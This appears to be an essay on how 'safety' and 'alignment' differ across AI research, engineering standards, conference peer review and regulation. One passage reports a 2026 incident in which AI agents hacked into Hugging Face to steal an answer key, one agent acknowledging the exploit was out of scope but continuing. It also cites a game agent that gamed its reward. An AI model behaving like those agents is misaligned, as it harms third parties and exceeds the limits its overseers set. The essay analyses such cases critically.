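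The number 32 is rough because a program grouped the abstracts by vocabulary. A paper could be placed in this group because it discussed jailbreaks (ways round a model's refusals), whether or not it defined alignment. When the annotators labelled each paper's target by hand, the most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that didn't clearly state a target. Safety was the most common of the other labels. The review's keywords did not include "safety", so it missed papers that use that word but few of the keywords.

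These papers treat safety as a part of alignment, one of several things to which a model can be aligned. Roytburg and Miller do too, describing safety and ethics as two tracks of alignment research, the first concerned with controlling AI and the second with justice. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes safety and alignment nearly equivalent, since it requires alignment research to provide evidence that hazardous behaviours are absent and to limit the worst outcomes. By that standard, a model's failures in 0.1 per cent of cases are more informative than its score of 99.9 per cent.

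### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf wants to keep alignment and safety apart. Her argument, from 2023, has roughly this structure:

1. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviours match human values.
2. A system requirement is a statement of what a system should do to satisfy people's intentions or needs, which are themselves subjective human values.
3. Value alignment is therefore one type of system requirement.
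4. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or assets, and a system can do such harm while meeting its specification.
5. Alignment is therefore not enough for safety, and nobody should treat it as a part of safety.

Khlaaf thinks that confusing the two has allowed developers to "abdicate safety" by treating a system that meets its intent as a safe one.

In her example, one system requirement for an automated car is that it shall get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The requirement doesn't mention other traffic, so a car could satisfy it by cutting in front of a van. A safety requirement derived from it is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

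Suppose that the car is doing 10 metres per second and a van in the next lane is approaching from behind at 14. The van has to lose 4 metres per second. At the permitted limit this takes 2 seconds, during which the van gains

4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 metres

on the car. If its driver takes a second to react, the van gains another 4 metres first. The car may therefore change lanes only if the van is more than 8 metres behind. Otherwise it has to stay where it is and perhaps miss the turn, which defeats the passenger's intention but hurts nobody.

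The example supports the claim that a system can do harm while meeting its specification, but it gives less support to the last part of the conclusion, that alignment isn't part of safety. The rule about the van is also a requirement, as Khlaaf's own term "safety requirement" shows, so calling alignment a requirement doesn't put it outside safety. The two rules differ in that someone wrote the one about lanes by asking what passengers want, and the one about the van by asking who could get hurt.

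Subjectivity cannot separate alignment from safety either, because both depend on value judgments. Khlaaf calls alignment measures "subjective at best", but her definition of safety covers "undesirable" effects as well as harmful ones, and someone has to decide which effects are undesirable. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, tolerable risk explicitly depends on the current values of society.

### Three hard cases

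Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to plan the fastest routes. The agent sends vans down a narrow street past a school as the children are leaving, and the company knows this and doesn't mind. By Christiano's definition, the agent is aligned with the company. An engineer could still find the risk to the children intolerable, which would make the agent aligned but unsafe.

Gabriel and Keeling could deny that the system is aligned, because it favours the user at the expense of society. Their definition fits this case better, but including harm in the definition has a drawback. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers might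 reasonably have considered it aligned. If Transformers later contributed to a disaster, a definition based on consequences would make the system misaligned in retrospect.

Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance, as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. This rule handles the Transformer case without excusing the delivery company, which could easily have foreseen the danger to the children. Engineers similarly estimate risk before any accident has happened.

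A system can also be safe without being aligned, because it may have no means of doing harm. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a computer racing game. Its training rewarded a high score, and it went in circles collecting points without finishing the race. The agent wasn't doing what its designers wanted, but it could do no harm beyond wasting electricity.

A powerful misaligned model, by contrast, is a hazard even on a disconnected disk, like the blade in the locked storeroom. The risk may be tolerable as long as the disk stays disconnected, and someone has to make sure it does.

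The hardest case for Khlaaf is a system whose stated intent includes avoiding harm. Suppose the specification for a clinic's assistant says it must never harm a patient. If the assistant met this specification, it would harm no patient, so premise 4 seems to fail. Khlaaf answers that developers need risk assessment and additional oversight however good the intent is, because complex systems with well-meant specifications still produce harms that nobody has explored.

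Her answer works well if "aligned" means that the assistant is trying to avoid harm. Such an assistant may still recommend penicillin to a patient whose allergy is missing from the records. A hazard analysis would look into how allergies go missing from records, and might lead to a rule that a nurse asks every patient about them. Someone who defines alignment by results can say that the assistant was never aligned. But to show in advance that an assistant is aligned in that sense, a developer would have to do the same hazard analysis.

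Hazard analysis has limits too, because it can't list hazards that don't exist yet. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same skill could be used to cause harm. Engineers would have to repeat the assessment while the system was in use to catch this hazard.

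### When the goal is the hazard

Defenders of alignment can argue that a misaligned goal seems to be a hazard in itself for an agent that can act on the world. This is a better reply than adding "avoid harm" to the specification. The paperclip story is an extreme example. An agent with such a goal and enough power would be dangerous in almost any setting. Changing the goal would remove the danger at its source, and engineers prefer this kind of protection to guards and instructions.

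A milder case occurred in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the aim as stealing an answer key. It accepts that in a sense the AI was only following OpenAI's instruction to answer a question, but argues that misalignment was always going to look like this. Großmann reports that METR called it a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that they should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

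Part of Khlaaf's own account supports this reply. She writes that safety also covers harm from failures in the attempt to meet the intent. Agents that go outside their intended scope have failed in this way. She also describes safety functions as reducing how often a hazardous event happens or how bad its consequences are. Better training reduces the frequency if it makes agents break into other companies less often.

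The incident also shows why an engineer wouldn't rely on training alone. If the agents had been unable to reach outside systems, Hugging Face would have been protected whatever they were trying to do.

Alignment can reduce risk, but it is only part of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year and try a harmful shortcut in one task out of 10,000. A sandbox stops nine of the 10 attempts. The agents also cause two accidents a year through honest mistakes, such as acting on a wrong record, so the company can expect three harmful events a year. If better training makes the shortcuts ten times rarer and the sandbox still stops nine in ten, the expected total falls to 2.1. Perfectly aligned agents would still cause the two accidents.

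Großmann takes a similar position, calling alignment "an important form of risk control" but not a complete technical solution. He adds that a group of aligned agents may not itself be aligned. In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, teams of agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, although all the agents used models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives Claude. Großmann acknowledges that nobody had shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* raises the possibility that AI systems end up aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people.

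Both sides can accept that a system may do harm while meeting its specification. They disagree about premise 3, that alignment is a type of requirement. If alignment means that a system behaves as someone specified, which is close to the working definition in the Singapore Consensus, then Khlaaf is right that it is a requirement and that developers need a separate analysis of harm. If it means what a trained agent is trying to do, as it does for Christiano, then it is a property of the machine rather than a requirement, like the sharpness of a blade. A requirement can specify how sharp the blade should be, but the blade's actual sharpness is what injures the operator.

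Khlaaf defines value alignment in almost the same words as the Asilomar principle, but her definition applies to AI systems in general, while the principle applies only to "highly autonomous" ones. Whether alignment describes a requirement or a goal makes a large difference for an agent that can choose its own means, but little for a program that sorts photographs.

Nobody can yet inspect a model's goals as an assessor can inspect a blade. An engineer who listed misaligned goals as a hazard would therefore have to judge that hazard from the model's behaviour, for example by counting how often agents went beyond their assigned task and checking what they could access when they did.

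## How peer review and rebuttals shape safety claims

Other researchers review a machine learning paper before a conference publishes it. If the paper calls a robot "safe" or a theorem a "guarantee", they may object to the word, overlook it, or ask for a stronger result.

Suppose a team submits a paper called "Guaranteed Safe Navigation for Warehouse Robots". Its theorem shows that the average number of unsafe steps per episode converges to 25 as training continues, which is a much weaker result than the guaranteed safety in the title.

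No study seems to have compared the use of words such as "safe" and "guarantee" in the submitted and published versions of papers. Researchers have measured how often reviewers disagree, how often a reply changes a score, and how many of their promises authors keep. Those results show what pressures the team would face, but any effect on its paper's title has to be inferred.

### Submission

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best-known general conferences in machine learning. The NeurIPS (2026) instructions for authors allow nine pages for the main text. Proofs can go in an appendix of any length, but authors should treat it as "optional reading" for reviewers. The robot team needs most of its nine pages for experiments, so the assumptions behind its theorem could easily end up in the appendix.

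The compulsory NeurIPS checklist works against this. Authors must say whether the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's scope, and whether the paper discusses its limitations and states every assumption behind each theorem. NeurIPS also asks them to consider how those assumptions might fail in practice. The team's theorem assumes that training continues indefinitely, so a careful answer would mention that a real robot eventually stops training.

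But the checklist doesn't require anyone to define "safe". The team could sincerely answer that its claims match its results, because in its own field a safe policy is one whose average cost stays under a limit. Authors may also mention goals they haven't reached, as long as they make this clear, so the introduction can still begin with the goal of robots that never hit anyone.

Other conferences have similar rules. ICML (2024) asked authors nearly the same questions about claims, limitations and assumptions. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several language processing conferences, tells authors to reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they tested only a few datasets. ICLR has traditionally encouraged a reproducibility statement instead of requiring a checklist. ICLR (2026) required people to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for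 the result. It rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications.

### Who reads the paper

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. The conference had 17,886 reviewers, some of whom had to serve because they had submitted papers. At ICLR, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each.

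Neither ICML nor NeurIPS requires reviewers to read appendices. NeurIPS (2026) says reviewers should examine a theory paper's core arguments but needn't verify every line, and should judge its assumptions partly by the "standard norms of the existing literature". If earlier papers on safe reinforcement learning proved results that hold only at convergence, a reviewer who follows this advice has little reason to object to another such paper. The rule makes sense for mathematics, where a theorem with strong assumptions can be a useful step towards a better one, but a warehouse manager who reads only the title may not realise that the safety claim depends on those assumptions.

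Reviewers can also miss plain mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and human reviewers identified it in only one of 79 reviews. An overstated title is easier to notice than a flaw in a proof, but reviewers will object to it only if they think it is overstated.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by an American expert committee, describes "minimal interaction" between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. In the committee's account, machine learning researchers look for general solutions that work in many environments and mostly study a component's performance in isolation, while safety engineers want a specification and a way to trace and interpret what each component does. The committee's main finding is that the two communities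 have to reconcile their methods, standards and cultures before safety-critical systems can get the full benefit of machine learning.

The National Academies illustrate the gap with two numbers. The best image classifier they cite is right on 97 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, whereas they give 10⁻⁹ as a common limit on a safety-critical system's error rate. The comparison is rough because the classifier's score is based on mistakes per photograph, including harmless ones such as confusing two breeds of dog, while the IEC 61508 targets for continuous operation are based on dangerous failures per hour. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how many pictures the camera takes (30 a second is 108,000 an hour), which mistakes matter, and how often another sensor would catch them. The committee accepts that other sensors make a difference, since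 it recommends adding radar and other safeguards so that the system can be more dependable than its classifier.

The committee considered only physical harm and left out chatbots. It seems likely that none of the robot paper's reviewers would have worked with a safety standard, but this isn't certain because the committee didn't count how many conference reviewers were safety engineers.

Authors can submit a paper to NeurIPS as "use-inspired", in which case reviewers should check that the use is real and consider earlier work from outside machine learning. Authors still have to explain jargon from the field of application to a machine learning audience. For example, they would have to explain "safety integrity level" but might not have to explain "safe policy".

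The NeurIPS code of ethics contains the definition of safety closest to the engineers'. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could "harm, injure or kill people", including through side effects and misuse. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review under "Safety and security". A reviewer might well decide that the robot paper raises no ethical problem and never connect the code's definition of safety with the word in the paper's title.

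Reviewers also flag papers inconsistently. In a 2021 experiment, two separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more than by chance.

### Reviews written with AI

ICML ran a randomised experiment in 2026 on rules for reviewers' use of language models. One group could not use them at all, while the other could use them to understand a paper and polish the text of a review, but not to judge the paper. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance rates, which were 27.0 per cent under the strict rule and 26.5 per cent under the looser one. Reviews under the looser rule were about 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

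Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment provides better evidence about the rules than about the effects of AI. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the strict rule admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. An AI-text detector classified only 52.2 per cent of reviews under the strict rule as written by people. Such detectors make mistakes, and survey respondents may not admit everything.

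Under the looser rule, a reviewer could ask a model what a safety integrity level is, but not whether the robot paper's title overstates its theorem. This restriction is unfortunate because a language model may well contain more information about engineering standards than the reviewer has. But a model trained on thousands of machine learning papers may not flag "guaranteed safe" as odd.

In 2026, ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee each paper's review, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. It left the chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

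### How much depends on luck

Each reviewer gives a paper a score. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments on how much a paper's outcome depends on who reviews it. In each, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9 per cent. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23.0 per cent. Each committee in 2021 accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers. If both had chosen at random, the expected rate of disagreement would have been

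2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351

or 35.1 per cent. So the committees did better than chance, but about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejects for the other (49.5 per cent in 2014 and 50.6 per cent in 2021). *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the noise in ICLR's reviews from 2017 to 2025, tested its method against these experiments, and its simulation closely matched the 2021 rate of disagreement.

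Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of such papers for their views, the chairs said in 48 per cent of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. But in some cases one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. The experiment was also flawed because some authors replied in detail only to the committee that seemed more favourable.

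Neither experiment recorded objections to particular words, but those objections presumably depend on luck too. Suppose one reviewer in ten would object to "guaranteed" in the robot paper's title, and the paper gets four reviewers. The chance that nobody objects is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If someone objects and the conference rejects the paper, the team can submit it to another conference under the same title. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

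### The rebuttal

Authors then see the reviews and write a reply, called a rebuttal. At NeurIPS they have up to 10,000 characters for each review. They can report new results but cannot upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. CoRL, a robot learning conference, allows a one-page rebuttal and no revision (*New this year*, 2026). ICLR has let authors upload new versions during the discussion, so reviewers there can see whether the title has changed.

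*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (Gao, Eger and colleagues, 2019) compared review scores before and after rebuttals at ACL 2018, a leading conference on language processing. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) did the same for two years of ICLR.

| Conference | Scores compared | Raised | Lowered | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 245 (6%) | 248 (6%) | 3,377 (87%) |
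| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 4,666 (17%) | 359 (1%) | 21,853 (81%) |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 10,728 (23%) | 640 (1%) | 34,985 (75%) |

Most reviewers didn't change their scores after rebuttals. At ACL, scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Gao and colleagues found that a reviewer's final score depended mainly on their initial score and the other reviewers' scores. The authors' reply made a small but statistically significant difference.

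Replies seem to matter more at ICLR, particularly for papers near the borderline. About 56 per cent of the 2025 papers whose average score rose were accepted, compared with 8 per cent of those whose average stayed the same. ICLR accepts about 30 per cent of papers, and Kargaran and colleagues estimate that score changes pushed nearly a fifth of the papers initially in the top 30 per cent out of that group. They also found that replies with evidence were more likely than vague ones to precede a higher score. These findings don't prove that the replies caused the changes, because reviewers could also see one another's opinions.

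If a reviewer objects to "guaranteed safe", the robot team can give in and change a few words. It can also run more experiments and keep the title, or reply that the phrase has this meaning in its field. That reply might work quite well. When Gao and colleagues rated authors' replies to reviewers, the strong ones were specific and often rejected the criticism, while the weak ones politely admitted the fault and made vague promises to fix it. The ratings were subjective, and the collection doesn't include the papers, so it can't show whether any wording changed.

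Rebuttals can also lead a team to claim more. If a reviewer says that limiting unsafe steps only on average isn't much of a contribution, the team has a reason to add a second theorem or make the first sound more important.

ICLR 2026 lost most of the score changes that usually follow rebuttals. Someone exploited a fault in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its value before the rebuttals and assigned new area chairs, who had to judge from the unfinished discussions how they would have ended. If a team had already persuaded a reviewer about its title, the score no longer reflected that, and the new chair had to notice it in the discussion.

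### The decision and the final version

Area chairs recommend whether to accept a paper and can overrule the reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that some area chairs found serious problems the reviewers had missed, which led the conference to reject papers with high scores, and that others argued successfully for papers the reviewers disliked. So one area chair who knows the engineering meaning of "safe" could catch a misuse of the word that reviewers missed. But the usual decision is to accept or reject the whole paper, and few chairs would reject good work over a word in its title. Some conferences accept papers on condition that the authors make specific changes, which would suit this case better.

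For the final version of an accepted paper, NeurIPS expects authors to revise in response to the reviews and gives them an extra page, which could hold the missing assumptions. They can also edit the title and abstract, but not substantially. ICML (2025) also let authors change titles and abstracts at this stage. After the reviewers have finished their work, NeurIPS asks for a short, jargon-free summary for the general public. Removing jargon could easily make the claim stronger, for example by replacing "satisfies a cost constraint in expectation" with "stays safe".

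Nobody routinely checks whether authors keep the promises they make in rebuttals. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to find promises in ICLR 2025 rebuttals and check whether the final papers fulfilled them. They found 84,739 promises in 7,192 papers, about 12 per paper, and judged that authors had broken 24 per cent of them. Of the broken promises, 28 per cent concerned experiments or comparisons, 16 per cent concerned a discussion (usually of limitations), and 8 per cent concerned clarifying a concept or definition.

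These figures may be much too high. When Chen and Gurevych tested three models, the models matched people's answers only 74 to 78 per cent of the time. If authors had kept every promise, a model that misjudged a quarter of them would count 25 per cent as broken. The errors may not be distributed like that, but the study can't establish how many promises authors break. Chen and Gurevych also point out that a broken promise need not be dishonest. An experiment may prove inconclusive, or the authors may run out of time.

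One proposal is for conferences to list the promises authors make in rebuttals and require a response to each when they submit the final version. If a robotics team had promised to explain what "guaranteed" covers, it would see that promise on the list.

*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) compares first drafts and final versions of papers from EMNLP 2025, another conference on language processing. Papers with middling or low first scores tended to change more in length. This suggests that criticism leads to rewriting, but a change in length doesn't show whether a paper's claims became weaker.

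Researchers could study directly how peer review changes safety claims, because ICLR keeps old versions of papers public along with the reviews. They could collect papers with "safe" or "guarantee" in the title or abstract and see how often the wording changed after a reviewer objected to it. They would also need to compare these with similar papers whose wording drew no objection, since authors revise their wording for many other reasons.

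### Wishful names

Computer scientists have worried about such words since 1976, when Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics" in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 understands. His examples included the General Problem Solver, an early program whose name he thought had caused a lot of needless excitement.

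Applied to the robot paper, the test would replace "safe policy" with "policy with an average cost below 25". Readers could then see what the theorem proves, and would want to know why 25 is low enough. Guide 51 gives similar advice about "safety helmets". A researcher could reply that every field needs short names, and that "safe reinforcement learning" helps people find one another's work. That defence is fair for readers who know the convention.

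In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt took up McDermott's complaint. They objected to overloaded terms, which have an exact technical meaning but are used for something else, and to new technical terms with attractive everyday names, which lead readers to assume the everyday meaning without an argument for it. "Safe" has both problems because it already had a technical meaning in engineering and also has an everyday meaning that almost everyone thinks they know.

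Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised mathematics that impresses readers without supporting the main claim. They mentioned the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training method. The paper included a theorem that Adam converges on a simpler class of problems than the neural networks it is mostly used to train, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam works well anyway, so the mistake did little practical harm, but a similar mistake could endanger people if a robot relied on the theorem to keep them safe. Lipton and Steinhardt thought reviewing had become part of the problem, because submissions were growing faster than the supply of experienced reviewers.

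In "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research", Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed the reasons given for valuing the work in 100 highly cited papers. The papers came from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They most often appealed to values such as performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 per cent explained how the work met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its possible harms. Highly cited papers may differ from ordinary ones, and there is less to say about harm in a paper on a general training method than in one on robots.

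NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, after all of those papers had appeared. It now asks authors to consider harms from a technology that works correctly, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. Car engineers make a similar division, with separate standards for malfunctions and for intended functions. But papers that present general methods needn't mention harms to which the work has no direct path, and many papers on safe reinforcement learning are of this kind. Few of the safety abstracts that Silva and Oduro counted mentioned harm to people, which suggests that safety papers still don't usually say who could be harmed.

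### How a standard gets approved

A standards committee spends much longer on its wording. Experts write a draft, and the national standards bodies send comments on it. Each comment goes into a table with the clause it concerns and the change the commenter wants. The committee later has to add a written response to each comment, even one that objects to a single word, such as "tolerable" in clause 3.

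The national bodies then vote. An ISO/IEC guide needs approval from at least 75 per cent of those voting. An ISO international standard needs two thirds of the committee's participating members to vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. A country that votes against a draft has to give technical reasons, or its vote doesn't count.

This procedure gives one definition a good deal of authority, but an assessor still has to examine a particular machine to determine whether it meets that definition. At a conference, the same few reviewers decide both whether the robot team uses "safe" in an acceptable sense and whether the robot is safe in that sense, usually without seeing the robot.

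The procedure for standards has serious faults of its own. A new standard usually takes about three years, and by then a language model that was current at the first draft is long out of date. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so a doctoral student may have to pay to learn what engineers mean by a safety function. Employers generally pay for the time and travel of the experts who write the standards, which gives an advantage to companies with products to sell. Manufacturers usually pay the assessors as well.

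Conferences are more open than standards committees in some ways. Anyone can read the reviews and replies for an ICLR paper, even a rejected one, whereas comments on a draft standard generally stay within the committees. Standards bodies also don't seem to have run anything like the NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees separately reviewed the same papers, so it is hard to know how often a second committee would have chosen a different definition or limit.

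### Publishing without either process

NeurIPS lets the robot team post its paper online as a preprint before or during review. The conference's preprint template puts "Preprint. Work in progress." at the foot of the page, but a journalist or an official may not know how much that matters. If a reviewer later gets the team to drop the word "guaranteed", the earlier version will probably still be online, and people may already have cited it.

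AI companies describe their own tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. A system card needs no approval from conference reviewers or national standards bodies, though a company may invite outside evaluators to contribute. Their great advantage over conference papers is that they appear when people are deciding whether to use the model. A reviewed paper about that model might come out six months later, when the company may already have replaced the model.

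## What the difference costs policymakers

Officials who regulate AI read company system cards and research papers, and they write laws, codes and guidance in which "safety" needs a definite meaning. If an official text uses the engineers' sense, a company has to show that the risk from a system in use is tolerable, whereas a good refusal rate may be enough under the sense common in machine learning.

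### How official texts use the word

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to protect "health, safety and fundamental rights" and puts most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. Roughly, a system is high-risk if it is used for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, or if it is a "safety component" of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside assessment under other EU law.

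The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the legal definition of a safety component. The definition now covers any component that fulfils a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and any component whose failure or malfunction endangers them. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger someone.

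An engineer would recognise most of this definition, but two parts of it are narrower than engineering practice. The provider decides what a system's intended purpose is, whereas engineers derive safety functions from a hazard analysis. The definition also refers to "failure or malfunctioning", but a system can be dangerous while working as designed. For example, an AI system that sets the speed of a lift's doors to save time might close them too fast for a man with a walking frame. The provider could argue that the system isn't a safety component, because it was intended only for efficiency and didn't malfunction. Car engineers wrote ISO 21448 to deal with dangers that arise without a malfunction.

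The same regulation also uses "safety" much as machine learning researchers do. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent this. The preamble's examples, refusal training and content filters, are the methods that papers on "safety alignment" study. Under the preamble, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, even if users try foreseeable ways round them, so a good benchmark score alone is not enough.

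The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a manufacturer relies on such a standard and the EU's Official Journal has cited it, the law presumes that the manufacturer complies, which the European Ombudsman calls the "presumption of conformity". The Commission checks each standard against the Act before it is cited, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standards bodies therefore settle much of what a provider has to do in practice.

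Those standards are late. A Council of the European Union timetable shows their deadline moving from April 2025 to August 2026. As an exceptional measure to save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that an AI draft could skip its formal vote if the public consultation went well. Under this measure, the bodies hold comments from the consultation until the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A country that objects to a definition may therefore see it published unchanged. Lawmakers also postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components.

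The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. Like the part of IEC 61508 on careful development, it covers a provider's quality management: who is responsible for what, which documents the provider keeps, and how it controls changes. A company could follow EN 18286 conscientiously without showing how dangerous its product is.

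CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), issued for consultation in May, is closer to ISO/IEC Guide 51. It uses the same definition of risk and much the same procedure. The drafters say they started from the established principles of product safety. The draft requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level.

The EU has a code of practice whose "Safety and Security" chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it doesn't give companies the presumption of conformity. The chapter covers "systemic" risks from a model, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that a company must assign four responsibilities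 for managing these risks, including "risk assurance". Assurance here is a job inside the company, whereas engineers use the word to mean justified confidence in a particular claim.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its definition of safety, taken from an international standards document, is that an AI system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST treats security, privacy and fairness as separate characteristics. This is close to the meaning of safety in engineering standards, though NIST's definition omits the word "tolerable".

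The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, defines safety much more broadly. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) point out in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that its definition includes preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes".

| Text | What "safety" covers | Who decides when the risk is low enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "safety component" | Health and safety of people, and property | The provider, under the draft standard |
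| EU code, "Safety and Security" | Systemic risks from the most capable models | The provider, in its own published framework |
| NIST framework | Life, health, property and the environment | The organisation that uses the framework |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Accidents and malicious use | Left to governments |

None of these texts contains a number like the ones in IEC 61508. Under Guide 51, the tolerable level of risk depends on the current values of society, but under the EU's draft standard and its code, a company proposes its own level. The draft limits that choice by calling for objective criteria, which a regulator can ask to see. An official who reads that a provider found its residual risk "acceptable" still needs to ask who set the criteria.

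### Two renamed institutes

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, to evaluate the risks of frontier models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and put more weight on national security and crime. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This changed the remit, since the institute had earlier counted systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". Other work, including research on safety cases, continued under the new name.

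In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to evaluate foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

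Neither government replaced the machine learning sense of "safety" with the engineering sense. Both before and after the change, the institutes would have been little help to someone who wanted to know whether a warehouse robot was safe to work beside.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

Lin and colleagues use "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for preventing deliberate attacks. They illustrate the difference with a message altered in transit. Suppose a hospital computer sends an infusion pump the dose 50, followed by the sum of its digits, 5. If electrical noise turns the 50 into 58, the digits add up to 13 instead of 5, and the pump rejects the message. An attacker who wants the pump to give the same wrong dose can change the sum to 13 as well, so to stop the attacker, the hospital needs a code that nobody can calculate without a secret key.

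Zhao, the computer scientist in Wuhan who wrote about the Chinese word *anquan*, instead asks whether the harm passes from the system to its surroundings or from the surroundings to the system. He takes this test from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby.

The two tests classify one of the most common subjects in AI policy differently. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, the act is deliberate, so Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem. By the other test it is a safety problem, because the harm passes from the chatbot to the world. The *International AI Safety Report* also counts it under safety, and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference such as hacking or leaks. A government can therefore rename a safety institute a security institute while its staff continue to test the same models with the same harmful requests.

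The distinction behind the British renaming is nearly lost in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Zhao gives other examples of what translation loses. Some engineers study "security-informed safety", which means taking possible attacks into account when arguing that a system is safe. Translated word for word, this becomes "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". The engineers' slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" would become "if it is not *anquan*, it is not *anquan*", which is trivially true and no longer works as a warning.

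In May 2026 Zhao proposed that Chinese researchers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Chinese officials already use *anbao* for protecting people and premises, for example in an arrangement between China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police. Zhao expects readers to object that the word doesn't sound like computing, and answers that computing borrowed "firewall" from construction and "sandbox" from children's play.

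Zhao doesn't propose renaming existing laws and standards, such as China's cybersecurity law, whose title contains *anquan*. This makes his proposal easier to adopt, but the ambiguity would last longest in the documents officials use most. Foreign officials who read Chinese policies in English also depend on translators to choose "safety" or "security" each time *anquan* appears. Zhao argues from examples and has not measured how often the confusion leads to wrong decisions.

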